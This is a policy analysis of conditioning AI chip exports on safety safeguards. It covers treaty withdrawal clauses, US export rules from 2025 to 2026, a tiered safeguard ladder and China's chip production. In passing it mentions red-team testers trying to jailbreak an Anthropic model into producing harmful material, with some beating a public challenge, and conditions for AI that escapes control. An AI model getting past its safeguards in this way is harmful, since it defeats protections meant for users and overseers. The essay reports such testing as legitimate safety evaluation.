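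A finished model is the easiest form of access to withdraw if the supplier offers it as a service and keeps the weights. Such a service might satisfy a country that wants better medical advice and does not want to train models. It offers almost nothing to a government that wants its own AI industry, because the provider decides what the model will do and may be able to read officials' queries. If the supplier hands over the weights instead, the recipient gains independence, but access becomes harder to revoke than with chips because nobody can recall every copy of a file.

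The features that let suppliers withdraw access are also the ones a recipient would most like to remove. Whether this ruins the bargain depends partly on who controls those features. Belfield mentions multiparty control, in which a large training run can start only after every designated party approves it cryptographically. If the suppliers' own chips worked this way, recipients could also hold a veto, and the arrangement would look less like dependence. But the United States would then have to let other governments block its training runs, and it has shown no sign of wanting to do so.

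A more promising way to meet both of O'Keefe's demands is to restrict what the chips can do, instead of giving someone the power to turn them off. For example, chips with slow connections between them can run models but can hardly train them. Belfield thinks members could sell such chips to states they would not trust with ordinary ones. If one of these states left, its hospitals could keep running their models, and the suppliers would have little to switch off. But the state would have given up frontier training from the start, and the protection would weaken if developers learned to train large models over slow connections.

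### Whether old chips lose their value

Belfield expects expulsion to work mainly because chips age too quickly to be worth stockpiling, a claim that is easy to test with numbers.

Suppose the members expel a state that owns 100,000 H100-equivalents and finds no substitute for American chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, so the state would have held at most 0.7 per cent of it. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If growth continued at that rate, the state's share would fall to 38 per cent of its original size after one year and 15 per cent after two.

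Epoch AI also reports that the capacity of the chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Total capacity should grow at a similar rate, because if sales grow by a constant factor, the total sold to date eventually grows by the same factor. Growth of 2.5-fold a year would cut the share to 40 per cent in one year and 16 per cent in two. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimated that total capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which would cut the share to 30 per cent in one year and 9 per cent in two.

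A state that leaves falls behind even while its chips still work, because everyone else keeps buying. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says that AI hardware generally lasts for several years, although people dispute exactly how many. With 2.6-fold annual growth, chips sold in the previous two years make up about 85 per cent of the world's stock. If OpenAI had stopped buying chips at the end of 2023, it would have stayed at roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents instead of having about 17 times as many two years later.

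The loss is even greater for a state that wants to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves. Li finds that the world's capacity to run them grew 4.6-fold in a year, on an index that also includes memory and communication between chips. At that rate, an expelled state's share would fall to about 22 per cent of its former level in one year. Its companies would pay more than their competitors for the same work, and its army could run fewer agents than a rival's. Expulsion would punish a country that wants to compete much as Belfield says.

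But a dangerous training run takes the same number of operations however many chips other countries buy. At 40 per cent utilisation, the state could still complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days, or about 12 such runs in a year. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took no more than 10^26 FLOP to train. As recently as September 2024, the largest AI data centre in the world had 100,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI.

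Better algorithms also reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given capability. The next table shows how long the state's old chips would need to train a model that matches one that took 10^26 FLOP on the day the state left, assuming the state learns the new methods. The older estimate of algorithmic progress is threefold per year, and the sixfold estimate comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by Ho and colleagues.

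| Years since expulsion | Share of world capacity, relative to the day it left | Time needed at threefold progress | Time needed at sixfold progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 29 days | 29 days |
| 1 | 38% | 10 days | 5 days |
| 2 | 15% | 3 days | 19 hours |
| 3 | 6% | 1 day | 3 hours |

Progress may be faster still. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, where Scher and colleagues work, fitted a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached each level of ability with the least training compute. It found that the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. Even at 16, the 29-day run would take less than two days after a year. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the post objected that the result depends mainly on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers were widely thought to have used enormous amounts of compute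 to make up for inefficient methods. The objection seems fair, and sixfold is probably the safer figure for planning.

An expelled state would have trouble inventing these methods itself. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. A state with a fixed stock of chips could more easily carry out a final run than the thousands of experiments that precede it. It would therefore depend on methods that other developers published, or that it could steal or learn by hiring those developers' researchers.

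This makes openness among the remaining members risky. backslashN describes the argument in a proposal called Plan A that developers could safely publish better algorithms because inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to use them. A state that had left with 100,000 chips would have such a cluster but no inspectors. The members would have to keep new methods secret from it, perhaps for years, or accept that publishing them would make its old chips more dangerous.

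Expulsion is therefore better at punishing a competitor than at preventing a dangerous run. A government that cares about its share of the AI market, or about keeping up with a rival's army, loses most of what it had within two years, but one that wants a particular model needs its chips for only a month and could finish training before expulsion had much effect.

One remedy is to limit how many chips a state can accumulate before it leaves. With about 8,000 H100s, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take a year, which would give other governments time to notice and respond. But a buyer that wanted 30,000 chips for its hospitals, universities and companies would get only about a quarter of them. If training also became six times more efficient each year, then a year later the same 8,000 chips could complete an equivalent run in two months, so the limit would have to fall or each chip would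 need better safeguards.

### Leaving by notice

A state can also leave openly, as Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) allows on three months' notice after "extraordinary events". In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) reviews the exit clauses of this and other arms and environmental treaties to work out how a limit on AI training should end. He mistakenly gives the NPT's notice period as six months.

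That phrase leaves much to the judgement of the departing state. The United States used a similar clause in 2002 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had restricted its missile defences, arguing that it needed protection from terrorists and hostile smaller states. Many other parties to the NPT still do not recognise North Korea's withdrawal. Drafters have tried to make leaving harder. Under the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, a state must give twelve months' notice, and if it is fighting a war when that period ends, it stays bound until the conflict is over. A state could leave the Washington Naval Treaty without giving a reason, but it had to give two years' notice, after which the treaty lapsed for all parties.

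Finke recommends a four-month notice period for withdrawing from an agreement on AI. He imagines that a state outside the agreement, previously far behind, has obtained enough chips to train at the agreed limit and has begun building a data centre for them. The fastest any frontier data centre has been built so far is about four months, so members who gave notice as soon as building began could be free of the limit by the time the outsider was ready. Four months is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in a study he cites. If no outsider could realistically reach the frontier, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

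His reasoning is about protecting members from an outsider, but a chip bargain also has to protect them from a departing member. A state with 100,000 H100s of its own could complete four runs of 10^26 FLOP during a four-month notice period, or three during the NPT's three months. The safeguards would still bind it during that time, but the main penalty for ignoring them is expulsion, which does little to deter a government that has already announced its departure.

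A chip agreement would therefore need to let other parties respond as soon as a state gives notice that it is leaving. Suppliers could stop chip deliveries and cut off rented compute on the day they received the notice, and inspectors could seal the largest clusters until the state either reversed its decision or returned the chips. American nuclear cooperation agreements offer a partial model, since they let the United States demand its material back in certain cases. Even with such a clause, a government that refused to let inspectors in would keep its chips unless someone took them by force.

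Recipients have the opposite worry, that the supplier will leave. If the United States withdrew, as it did from the missile treaty, every country that relied on American licences, data centres or models could lose access even if it had followed the rules. Countries that owned their chips would at least keep them. An honest government therefore has a good reason to insist on ownership, but the supplier cannot easily distinguish it from a government that wants the chips for a breakout.

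Finke assumes that members cannot halt one another's AI development remotely and that great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Conditional access would also give any member that imports its chips a material reason to comply. That reason would be much weaker for the United States, which is one reason an American withdrawal would be hard to deter.

### A planned end

An agreement might also end because it has achieved its purpose. Finke found that none of the treaties he reviewed lists conditions for ending the whole treaty on that basis. They mostly deal with members that want to leave early. He considers this a serious omission for AI, because members could lose large economic gains if a limit lasted too long. He distinguishes between conditions for ending the agreement and conditions for raising the limit on training, which he would do in steps.

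Finke judges possible conditions for ending the limits mainly by how accurately they track the danger, then by how much sovereignty they leave to the members, how easily everyone can check them and whether earlier treaties have used them successfully. A fixed date is easy to check and has many precedents, but it arrives whether or not AI has become safer. A period without serious AI incidents is weak evidence of safety, and anyone who wanted the limits to stay could stage an incident. Progress in safety research and in society's ability to cope would be the most accurate test, but it is hard to define. Finke points to a 2025 experiment by Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, in which paid testers spent about 3,000 hours in total trying to make an AI system produce harmful material. None succeeded in all ten test cases, but several people beat a public version of the challenge within five days.

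Finke proposes postponing the choice. The limits would apply for five years while a new organisation proposed conditions for relaxing them. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the members could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Finke takes the idea from the 1985 convention on the ozone layer, whose members agreed to research the problem before settling on measures. That convention imposed no binding cuts in the meantime, but Finke would apply the limits from the first day because AI develops much faster.

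The plan's weakness is that an extension also requires agreement, so a government that wanted the limits gone could reject every proposed condition and then refuse to extend. Finke suggests that the consent of a chosen group of members might be enough. This would prevent a single small state from blocking progress but would bring back the complaint about two classes of states. He also notes that developers who expected a fixed limit to lapse would spend the last months preparing to train as soon as it did.

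In a chip bargain, those preparations would include buying chips. If world capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would be almost 120 times as large after five years, and much of the new hardware could be in countries that had bought it for permitted uses. Removing the limit in a single step would free all of that hardware for training, so Finke's gradual increases in the limit matter more here than in a treaty that doesn't cover chip sales. Before signing, a recipient would also want to know whether deliveries would continue after the last increase. By then the suppliers would no longer need its restraint, and the bargain itself would not oblige them to keep selling.

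## Sorting countries by safeguards instead of alliances

Since January 2025 American officials have tried three ways of deciding which countries get access to AI chips: a worldwide system of tiers, then deals with individual governments, and most recently a rule based on where a data centre's customers have their headquarters. All three sort countries mainly by their political relationship with the United States, but they also include security conditions that a system based on safeguards could reuse.

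### The tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration announced its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, on 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office. The rule sorted countries into three tiers with different access to AI chips. Companies could ship chips almost without limit to 18 close allies and partners, such as Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, remained cut off. All other countries, including India and Switzerland, were in a middle tier with caps on chip imports. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the 18 as places that protect technology well and have industries "aligned with the national security and foreign policy interests of the United States".

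Within the middle tier, a buyer could get more chips by meeting more conditions. The last column of the table shows how long a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take with each allowance at 40 per cent utilisation.

| Middle-tier allowance | H100-equivalents | Condition | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One buyer's small orders | 1,700 a year | No licence needed | 4.7 years |
| One country, 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 | A licence, with approval presumed | 58 days |
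| One country with an American agreement | 100,000 | Export controls, clean energy and technology security aligned with Washington's | 29 days |
| One approved local company, over two years | 320,000 | Strict security standards and reporting | 9 days |

The caps would have limited how closely middle-tier countries could follow the leaders, but would still have allowed them training runs of 10^26 FLOP. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries*, estimate that a company with 320,000 H100s would have been about a year behind the frontier by 2027.

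Officials measured the allowances in "total processing performance", or TPP, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The Bureau of Industry and Security's regulation (BIS, 2025) set the licence-free allowance at 26.9 million TPP a year, or 1,700 H100s. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* gives the country cap as 790 million TPP, or 50,000 H100s.

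Approved data-centre operators got the best terms. A company from a top-tier country that met the security standards could put up to 7 per cent of its worldwide AI computing capacity in any one middle-tier country, and up to 25 per cent in the middle tier as a whole. American companies also had to keep most of their advanced chips in the United States. The approval belonged to the company and applied in many countries, so officials were judging the operator's security at least as much as the host government's politics. BIS had begun approving data centres this way in October 2024. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded*, an operator that met the requirements once, in advance, could receive chips without a licence for each shipment.

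One part of the Diffusion Rule did depend on training. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, exporting the weights of a closed model (one whose weights are not published) required a licence if the model was trained with more than 10^26 operations. Importers using the top tier's exemption also had to promise not to rent their chips to a company from outside the tier for training such a model, unless BIS agreed. A company from inside the tier could train the same model on the same chips, and the rule did not require it to test the model for dangerous capabilities.

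Exporters would have had to comply from 15 May 2025, but that month the Trump administration abandoned the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply it and promised a replacement. Industry and several friendly governments had protested. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*, mention complaints from India and Israel, and note that Poland, Portugal and Switzerland were also missing from the top tier. A middle-tier government could double its allowance by signing an agreement, but the rule stated no way for any country to move up a tier, however carefully it regulated AI.

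### Deals with individual governments

The Trump administration turned to bargaining with one government at a time, beginning in the Gulf. In May 2025 it reached AI agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The first phase of the Saudi agreement reportedly covered 18,000 of Nvidia's latest chips, and officials were considering more than a million H100-equivalents for the Emirati company G42. The approvals in November 2025 were more modest. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, G42 and the Saudi company Humain could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Even the slightly older GB200 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so with that many chips either company could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about 33 days.

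A larger deal followed on 23 November 2026. Under the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's term for AI), Qatar may import up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for the national AI company, QAI, and the rest are for American-operated data centres in Qatar. Even if QAI's chips were no better than H100s, they could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days.

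All these approvals carried conditions. G42 and Humain had to meet security and reporting requirements. In Qatar, the requirements cover physical security, remote access and checks on customers, and BIS will monitor compliance continuously. These conditions guard against theft and diversion (the unauthorised transfer of chips to someone else). But the Department did not announce any limit on what the recipients could train or any requirement to test the resulting models.

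Political ties are easier to find. On 15 November 2026, eight days before its chip deal, Qatar joined the United States and eight other partners in signing a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026) describes it as part of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative, and as an attempt to reduce China's advantage in technology. Israel and the Emirates signed too. Two weeks later, Nvidia said its partners planned to use more than 200,000 of its chips in Israel by 2030, according to Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026). The countries that signed and the countries getting chips overlap a good deal, though the timing does not prove that chips were the reward for signing.

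Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, had suggested that recipients in the Gulf should, in return for chips, cut ownership ties with China, report regularly where the chips were and follow American guidance on cybersecurity. They also thought Washington could demand an end to joint military exercises with China, or more support for American positions at the United Nations. These conditions would protect American technology well, but they include no test for dangerous abilities in the models that Gulf companies train for themselves.

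In early 2026 American officials drafted a more general rule. Bloomberg's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported that companies would need permission to export almost any AI chip to any country. If one company wanted more than 200,000 GB300s in a single country, the host government would have to take part in the approval. TrendForce, citing Bloomberg, adds that only allies would qualify for exports on that scale, and only if they made strict security commitments and "matching" investments in American AI infrastructure. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* points out that the Diffusion Rule had never required investment. A neutral country with excellent safety rules and little money could still have applied for smaller shipments, but no company could have built up more than 200,000 GB300s there. The Commerce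 Department withdrew the draft on 13 March without giving a reason, according to Bloomberg's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

Separate deals are slow to negotiate. The Biden administration needed months to help Microsoft and G42 reach an agreement and never completed a broader one with the Emirati government. Four American departments can review each licence application, and any of them can vote to refuse it or add conditions. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy doubt that the government has enough staff to negotiate dozens of such deals at once.

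### The rule of November 2026

On 19 November 2026 BIS published a rule that formally rescinds most of the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights, which depended on how much computation went into a model. It also restores older licence requirements for several groups of countries and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. BIS cites a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers in these five countries will divert chips. Companies with American headquarters do not need the new licence if the exporters file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). A Malaysian hospital therefore needs a licence for chips that an American company in Malaysia can import without one.

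The other main provision covers data centres anywhere in the world. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing capacity to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. That is about 760 H100s, at 15,800 TPP each. They would take 38 days to complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP and more than ten years to complete one of 10^26. Morrison Foerster adds that the threshold applies to linked data centres as a group, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting one customer's work among them.

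The threshold measures how much capacity such customers receive, whatever they do with it. Suppose a data centre in Norway rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese hospital group that only runs finished models, and 50,000 to a Swiss company that is training a frontier model. Only the hospital group's business triggers the licence requirement. BIS made one exception based on use, for systems that recommend products and posts on shopping and social media sites. It was evidently willing to consider what the chips compute when doing so suited a large and harmless industry.

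The rule's stated purpose is to make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The BIS (2026) announcement describes the provision more simply as a way to stop buyers from getting around the limits on physical shipments. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy had recommended a narrower rule for the Gulf, which would have barred Chinese customers from remote training of advanced models and from military and intelligence uses. It would have let them keep buying other services, because their dependence on foreign clouds benefits the United States. This would have been closer to a control on activities, but it would still have applied only to customers from particular countries.

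The Department also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It could restrict imports from them, demand new licences or put companies on the Entity List of foreign organisations that face special export restrictions. A government can therefore lose access for tolerating evasion, but the rule offers no corresponding reward for good conduct.

### The argument for sorting by safeguards

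A supplier could instead put each country in a tier according to the safeguards it keeps. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, for example, would work this way. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. How dangerous a training run is depends on what developers train and how they protect it, whatever country they come from.
2. Outsiders can observe whether a state keeps its safeguards.
3. States will accept safeguards in order to get more chips.
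4. Suppliers will deliver to every state that qualifies and refuse those that do not.

At least for accidents and theft, it is hard to dispute that the danger of a training run depends on its safeguards rather than on the host country's alliances. If an allied company and a neutral one train the same model in the same way, a thief can steal the weights from either, and an accident that begins in a friendly country can spread just as far as one that begins elsewhere.

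Sorting countries by safeguards accounts much less well for what governments do with AI. The preamble to BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the Diffusion Rule, cites an American intelligence assessment that AI could support advanced military operations, cyberattacks and mass surveillance. A state can do all this with finished models while obeying every rule on training. It doesn't need an enormous number of chips either. An American government laboratory runs advanced nuclear simulations on 44,000 AMD chips, and Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy accept that tens of thousands of chips in the Gulf would be enough for nuclear weapons modelling and sophisticated intelligence analysis.

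Safeguards on training can replace nationality as the test for unsafe training, but a supplier needs some other test for dangers that come from how the chips are used. An exporter worried about strengthening a hostile army, for example, still has to consider which country is buying. Defenders of safeguard-based tiers can correctly reply that alliances are also an unreliable guide to use, since allied governments can spy on their citizens too, but this doesn't show that safeguards can replace alliances entirely.

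Anyone can look up a country's alliances, while checking its safeguards takes inspectors, equipment and the country's cooperation. But an exporter can't learn much from an alliance about whether a particular building is secure or whether the chips are still in it. American officials know this, so they required approved data centres to meet standards under the Diffusion Rule, and they intend to keep checking the sites in Qatar.

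Checking training is harder than checking locks and customer lists. Inspectors could start by checking registers and cluster sizes, and by comparing reports on large runs with power use. They could not yet reliably sort countries by the abilities of the models developed there, because governments do not agree on the tests. The premise is sound enough for tiers based on chips and sites, but it weakens as the tiers depend more on what the models can do.

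The Gulf deals are some evidence that states will make at least some changes to get chips. Companies there agreed to American security rules and reporting in exchange for access. However, they gave up little by doing so, because better locks and customer checks protect their own investment. A limit on training might prevent them from building the industry they wanted. Qatar has also shown its neighbours that a government can get 300,000 chips without any announced limit on training. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy warn that some governments may value chips less than Silicon Valley does.

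A supplier can attach stricter conditions to later orders, because AI chips need replacing every three to five years. The governments whose restraint matters most, those that could host frontier training, also want the most chips. A big enough reward could therefore plausibly persuade them, but nobody has tested this. The United States dropped the Diffusion Rule before anyone could see how many governments would sign an agreement to double their chip caps.

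The proposal does not depend entirely on governments changing their policies. Even if none did, sorting countries by safeguards would send more chips to those that already train AI carefully. It would then work as an embargo on careless states and, as embargoes usually do, harm residents who aren't responsible for the policy.

The American record since January 2025 is discouraging for countries that need suppliers to keep their word. One administration published a worldwide system, and the next abandoned it in four months. Officials then drafted another system and withdrew it about a week after it became public. The November 2026 rule took effect three days after the public could first read it, because the Commerce Department used a power to act without prior public comment. According to Wang (2026), in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole*, the rule also gives the Commerce Secretary wide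 discretion over which buyers need more safeguards. A government that spent two years building an inspection system for a promised tier might then find that the tier no longer existed.

Some of this uncertainty is deliberate. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy want Washington to tell middle-tier countries that they can be promoted, but not exactly which reforms would earn promotion, because vagueness preserves bargaining power. That advice suits a negotiator who wants several things at once, but it is bad for a scheme that asks a state to accept inspectors before it receives chips. The Nuclear Suppliers Group had a clearer rule and still exempted India from it in 2008.

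American export law lets officials review licence applications with a "presumption of approval", as the Diffusion Rule provided for each country up to its cap. They could apply the same presumption to countries that an independent body certifies as compliant. But the Commerce Department could withdraw the presumption as quickly as it granted it. An act of Congress would take longer to reverse, as would an agreement requiring the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan to also consent before anyone cut off a compliant state.

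This premise looks the weakest of the four. If it is false, the incentive fails, because a government has no reason to accept safeguards in exchange for chip access it does not expect to receive.

### Four hard cases

Under the Diffusion Rule, an ally on the list of 18 could import as many chips as it liked, even if it had no rules on frontier training. Sorting strictly by safeguards would stop that ally from building large clusters until it adopted some. An ally with no frontier developer could do that with a short law and a few inspectors. If it had one, the law would be harder to pass, and its government could reasonably ask why Washington in 2025 revoked its own requirement to report large training runs.

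Some allies could also retaliate. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy warn that Japan and the Netherlands might stop cooperating on controls over chip-making equipment if Washington restricted their access to chips. In the worst case they might relax existing controls, and Chinese factories could then catch up quickly. So punishing an ally for lax safeguards might lead to more unregulated chips in the world. It would be safer to leave the ally's existing chips alone, set a date for the new law and apply the condition only to new clusters large enough for frontier training. The delay would be a temporary concession to alliance politics.

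A non-democracy with strict rules raises the opposite problem. A monarchy that reported every large training run, had independent experts test its models and let inspectors into its data centres would be doing more about the danger of training than the ally above. If a supplier refused it chips because of its form of government, other monarchies would have reason to think that adopting safeguards wouldn't get them chips either.

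An autocracy that accepts the safeguards still warrants caution for two reasons. Its police could use the same chips to run surveillance software, which no training safeguard forbids. The safeguards may also be more fragile there, because the ruler can cancel them by decree and an engineer who reports a secret project risks prison. Inspectors who depend partly on whistleblowers will learn less than they would in a country with a free press.

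The supplier can address these concerns without excluding the country by forbidding particular uses and preferring forms of access that it can end quickly. It could also have American companies run the data centres, as they will for two-thirds of the chips in the Qatar deal. An American operator answers to American courts, although Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy point out that operators see little of what their customers do. The recipient may find this arrangement hard to accept, because it would have to follow strict rules and still not control most of the hardware.

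The third country regulates its own developers well, but some of its chips are smuggled abroad, where its safeguards don't apply. The November 2026 rule deals with this by requiring almost everyone in the country to apply for a licence. In May 2025, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy predicted the drawback of this method, which is that smuggling moves elsewhere. It had appeared in Southeast Asia after Washington restricted sales to the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023. They expected it to move again, perhaps to India or Latin America, and eighteen months later Brazil was on the list.

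Smugglers need a company willing to lose its chips, so judging buyers one by one makes more sense. An approved data centre with registered chips and regular location checks could keep importing, while an unknown reseller could not. The supplier would also have to shrink the exemption for small orders. Under the Diffusion Rule, 30 shell companies could have bought 51,000 H100s a year without a licence, more than the cap for the whole country. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy would have cut the exemption to about 300 chips per company and doubled it each year for three years as chips improved. The government's good record on training would still count, but the government would also have to show that it could find missing chips.

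The hardest case is a China that complies fully. Suppose it registered its clusters, admitted inspectors and kept to the same training limit as everyone else. If chip access depended only on safeguards, China would be entitled to as many chips as Japan. An American official worried about the Chinese military would refuse, which would not be unreasonable given the evidence about how chips are used. But if China could never move up a tier however well it complied, neutral countries would notice that the tiers were still based on alliances.

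The United States already allows some chip sales to China on conditions. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) describes the more favourable licensing policy that BIS adopted in January 2026 for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export. The text in the Federal Register limits total shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what American customers receive, and requires the buyer to screen its remote users. These conditions protect American supply and keep out certain customers, but they have little to do with how safely anyone trains a model. The volume limit is still a useful idea because it preserves an American lead without banning sales, and a supplier could raise the fraction as China accepted more safeguards.

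### A security floor and a ladder of safeguards

The hard cases suggest a mixed design. Every recipient state, ally or not, would have to meet minimum security conditions much like those in the Gulf deals. The number of chips it received would then depend on the training safeguards it accepted. The figures below are illustrative and are based on how long each stock of chips would take to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

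| Step | What the state accepts | What it can import, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Security floor | A chip register, secure sites, customer checks, no resale without permission | 8,000, plus slowly connected chips for running models |
| Reporting | Reports on large runs and tests of models before release | 30,000 |
| Approval | Permission before each large run, with inspectors on site | 100,000, under licences of less than a month |
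| Ceiling | The same training limit that the suppliers accept | No fixed number while inspections continue |

The checks get stricter as the time others have to react falls from about a year at the floor to three months on the second step and 29 days on the third. The numbers would have to fall as training methods improved.

The ally without frontier rules would start at the floor after its transition period. The monarchy could climb to the third step, with a ban on specified uses. In the country with a smuggling problem, only approved data centres could import above the floor until its officials could account for the chips. China could climb too, but its imports would also face a limit tied to American sales, which the suppliers would openly call a military precaution. If a single score combined safety and military concerns, officials could claim that a safety standard had excluded China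 when the real reason was strategic.

One drawback of the design is that Washington could no longer trade the same chips for lower tariffs, investment or votes at the United Nations, because any state that met the published conditions would be entitled to them. India could also fairly complain that caps based on the length of a training run are not adjusted for population. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy expected India to reach its cap under the Diffusion Rule quickly and wanted a higher one for it. Under this design, India could get more chips only by accepting more intrusive checks than a small country that needed fewer chips. The ladder would save officials many separate negotiations but require them to hire inspectors.

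The minimum standard for access is also the part most open to political influence. If the Commerce Secretary may decide that a country has a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, he can exclude a compliant country that Washington dislikes and admit a careless ally. A measurable standard, such as the share of registered chips that inspectors cannot find, would leave less room for this. American officials would have to accept the result even when it embarrassed an ally.

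China would get the worst terms of any state that complied. It would have to open its data centres to foreign inspectors as fully as the others did, but would receive fewer chips than they could.

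## What a state gives up by refusing the deal

A government that dislikes these terms can refuse them and make do with the chips and models it finds elsewhere. The supplier's leverage is the difference between what that government can do with conditional access and what it can do without it. The government will refuse if it values that difference less than the secrecy and freedom it would lose under the safeguards.

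How much a state gives up by refusing depends partly on the safeguard. Suppose a government wants 100,000 H100-equivalents to train its own frontier model. If it only has to report its large training runs, it can use the chips as planned. If its runs are capped at 10^24 FLOP, it could use the chips for little except running models that others had trained, and it might do nearly as well by refusing the deal and running a free Chinese model on a few thousand chips. Stricter safeguards therefore make the deal less valuable to the state, unless it mainly wanted the chips to run existing models.

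Some apparent alternatives to the deal also depend on the supplier. A company can get around the controls by renting American chips in a neighbouring country, but Washington can close that route once it identifies the customer. A state that refuses the deal can therefore count only on what remains after the supplier has tried to close the other routes. For most countries that isn't much, because they make no AI chips, but China makes many.

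### What China can make for itself

Huawei, China's largest AI chip maker, expected its AI processor revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, according to *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Its customers include Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. By July, Chinese chips had more than half of the domestic market, according to *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026).

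Huawei's output is tiny beside Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, makes assumptions generous to Huawei and also arrives at 4 per cent, down from 5 per cent in 2025 and falling to 2 per cent in 2027. Feith cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, of 1 to 2 per cent of American production. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* puts the figure below 1 per cent. Some of these estimates compare Huawei with Nvidia alone and others with all its American competitors, but the gap is very large either way.

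Memory is the main obstacle to Huawei making more processors. SMIC, the Chinese company that manufactures them, could produce tens of millions a year if it gave them all its advanced capacity, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. But each processor needs high-bandwidth memory, which American export controls restrict. Epoch AI's figure of 4 per cent already includes stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

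That forecast could be too low. Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year* that no Chinese manufacturer yet makes high-bandwidth memory in volume, but that Huawei is shipping its own without naming the source. If Huawei has found a supplier that can expand, the limit on its production will loosen sooner than Epoch AI expects.

Huawei's chips are also weaker. DeepSeek's researchers found that the Ascend 910C performed about 60 per cent as well as an H100, according to CFR. Feith writes that even the newer Ascend 950PR lags behind the H100, which dates from 2022. Huawei plans to start selling its next chip, the Ascend 960, in 2027. Chinese chips also run on software that Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes as unstable and poorly documented. Developers can train on these chips, but they spend more engineering time and have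 more failed runs.

These comparisons are relative, but a training threshold is a fixed amount of compute. The Institute for Progress expects Huawei to make between 62,000 and 160,000 B300-equivalents in 2026. A B300, one of Nvidia's recent chips, equals about 2.5 H100s, so this is 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents. Together, at 40 per cent utilisation, they could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 7 to 19 days. If the poorer software halved utilisation, the run would take two to five weeks. An industry with a hundredth of American output is therefore seriously handicapped, but it could still complete a single run of that size with little difficulty.

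### Licensed chips that China did not let in

In November 2026, about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Washington had licensed sales of the chip, but Beijing would not approve large imports. This is the most informative evidence on record about a potential supplier's leverage over China.

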